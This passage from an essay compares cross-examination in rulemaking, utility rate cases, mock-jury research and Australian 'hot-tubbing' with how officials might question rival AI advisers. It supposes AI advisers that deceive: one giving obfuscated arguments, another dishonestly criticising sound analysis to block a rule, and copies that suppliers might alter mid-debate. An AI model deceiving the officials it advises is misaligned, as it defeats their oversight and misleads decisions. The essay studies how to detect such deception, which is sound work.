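As a compromise, Congress in 1975 let people affected by a proposed Federal Trade Commission rule cross-examine witnesses, but only on disputed facts that mattered to the outcome. Barry Boyer, a law professor, studied the results for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. The Conference concluded that trial-like hearings were not an effective way to control an agency with very broad legal powers. The Commission's job was to stop "unfair" business practices, and questioning a witness about the facts seldom settles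 what is unfair. Jeffrey Lubbers, another scholar of administrative law, calculated in 2015 that rules also took longer under these procedures, about five and a half years compared with about three under the ordinary ones. Some of the gap may reflect how controversial the rules were.

### Rate cases

Cross-examination is better suited to hearings that have to settle a number. In most American states, a power company that wants to raise its prices has the burden of proving to a state commission that the increase is justified. Its experts file written testimony. The commission's staff, large customers and often a public advocate for consumers can demand the data behind this testimony, file their own and then cross-examine the company's witnesses.

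A typical dispute concerns how much profit shareholders need. One common method adds the dividend yield on comparable companies' shares to the expected growth of their dividends. Suppose the yield is 4%. The company's expert expects growth of 6.5% and recommends a return of 10.5%. The consumers' expert expects 5% and recommends 9%. If shareholders have $2 billion invested, the difference is worth $30 million a year before taxes. A commissioner with no training in finance can see that the experts disagree only about the growth forecast, and the cross-examiner can spend an hour on that forecast alone.

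The same experts testify in case after case, and their old testimony is public. If the company's witness told another commission last year that growth forecasts like this one run too high, a lawyer can read his words back to him. This is about as close as human hearings come to questioning a frozen copy of the witness, because he gave the earlier answer without knowing which answer would help his side in this case.

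Nobody has isolated the effect of cross-examination in rate cases. Opponents also get the company's data and have months to study it, which may matter more. Many cases settle before a full hearing. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that in Florida between 1976 and 2002, settlements involving the state's consumer advocate covered about 30% of the reviews of utilities' earnings but produced about three quarters of the price cuts. The prospect of cross-examination may have pushed companies to settle, but the advocate may also have settled mainly the cases in which big cuts were easy to get.

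### Mock juries and flawed science

Psychologists have tested more directly whether cross-examination helps non-experts notice bad evidence, with conflicting results. They show people a simulated trial in which an expert describes a study, and vary the quality of the study and the opposing lawyer's questions.

In *Reasoning About Scientific Evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) used a hostile workplace case and found that a cross-examination drawing attention to the scientific issues didn't make mock jurors any better at telling strong research from weak. But in *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence*, Austin and Kovera (2015) found that questioning could help. A control group is a set of people who don't get the treatment, so that researchers can see what would have happened without it.

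One possible explanation is that a missing control group is an easy flaw to understand once someone has described it. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave jury-eligible adults several versions of an expert's study. Participants rated the study lower than the sound version when it lacked a control group, but not when the experimenter could have biased the results or when a second factor could explain them. So a lawyer who asks about a control group is probably pointing out a flaw that jurors already partly notice. Officials may likewise follow a question about a missing baseline more easily than one about how an analyst weighted the data.

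*The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more skeptical of all expert testimony but no better at spotting flawed testimony. Suppose officials accept 80% of sound analyses and 60% of flawed ones, and hearing an opposing expert lowers both figures by 30 percentage points. They would then accept only 30% of flawed analyses, but they would also reject half of the sound ones, which would help a dishonest adviser who wants to block a rule.

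In all these trials the researchers planted the flaw, so the lawyer or the opposing expert could know exactly where it was. Even the encouraging result therefore applies to adviser B only after B finds the false step.

### Experts questioned together

Australian courts and tribunals developed another method, which lawyers call hot-tubbing, and English courts have also adopted it. The opposing experts first meet without lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. Then they testify side by side. The judge leads a discussion of each disputed point, and the experts can question each other.

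The people who run these hearings mostly like them. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated its use of the method in 2005, and most of its members thought it made conflicting evidence easier to compare. Judges in a small English pilot in Manchester, which the legal scholar Hazel Genn studied, were also positive. But these evaluations asked participants for their opinions, so they couldn't show whether the decisions were more often right. Gary Edmond, an Australian legal scholar, argued in *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009) that the method's supporters are too confident that experts will behave like impartial scientists once the lawyers step back. A confident expert may also dominate a modest one.

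The joint statement would be easy to adapt for AI advisers. Before the meeting, A and B could go through the boiler analysis and mark every figure as agreed or disputed. If they disputed only the filter's life, the official would know to focus on that. If they agreed that every figure was plausible but still disagreed about the total, checking another figure would be unlikely to help. The official couldn't tell from this alone whether A's argument was obfuscated or B was dishonestly criticizing a sound one, but could stop the debate and ask for evidence about the total.

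### Witnesses that can be copied

Some lessons from human hearings don't apply to AI witnesses. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that interrogating people works, to the extent that it does, because lying tends to make them stressed and an interrogator can exploit that. An AI system may show nothing comparable, so officials who are good at reading faces shouldn't expect that skill to help them question one.

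Cross-examining AI copies needn't take as long as the peanut-butter hearing, which needed twenty weeks with everyone in the room. The copies could answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, out of the official's sight. Using copies also avoids the problem trial lawyers have with witnesses who remember a question from the last time they were asked it.

But copies also have an advantage over human witnesses. Police question suspects separately because two people who invent a story without conferring will usually disagree on some details. Two copies of one AI system can invent the same details without conferring, because they think alike. Ten matching answers from ten copies of A therefore show that A is consistent, but they are no better evidence than one answer. To corroborate a fact, the official needs a source that doesn't depend on A.

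Cross-examination does not remove the difficulties that come from the judge. An official who hears two AI advisers may become skeptical of both, as the mock jurors did with human experts. Questioning also will not settle a dispute about values, such as how much the country should pay to prevent one death. The choice of questions also matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that true answers can still mislead, because their framing affects how a judge interprets the evidence. If B may show the official the one answer in which A admits a doubt, A should be allowed to show the next one, in which it explains why the doubt is small.

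This also depends on who keeps the copies. If A's supplier runs the system, the supplier could update the model between the statement and the question, or give the copy notes about the debate so far. The ministry, or someone independent it appoints, would have to save each copy with the model, its instructions and its files exactly as they were when A made the statement.
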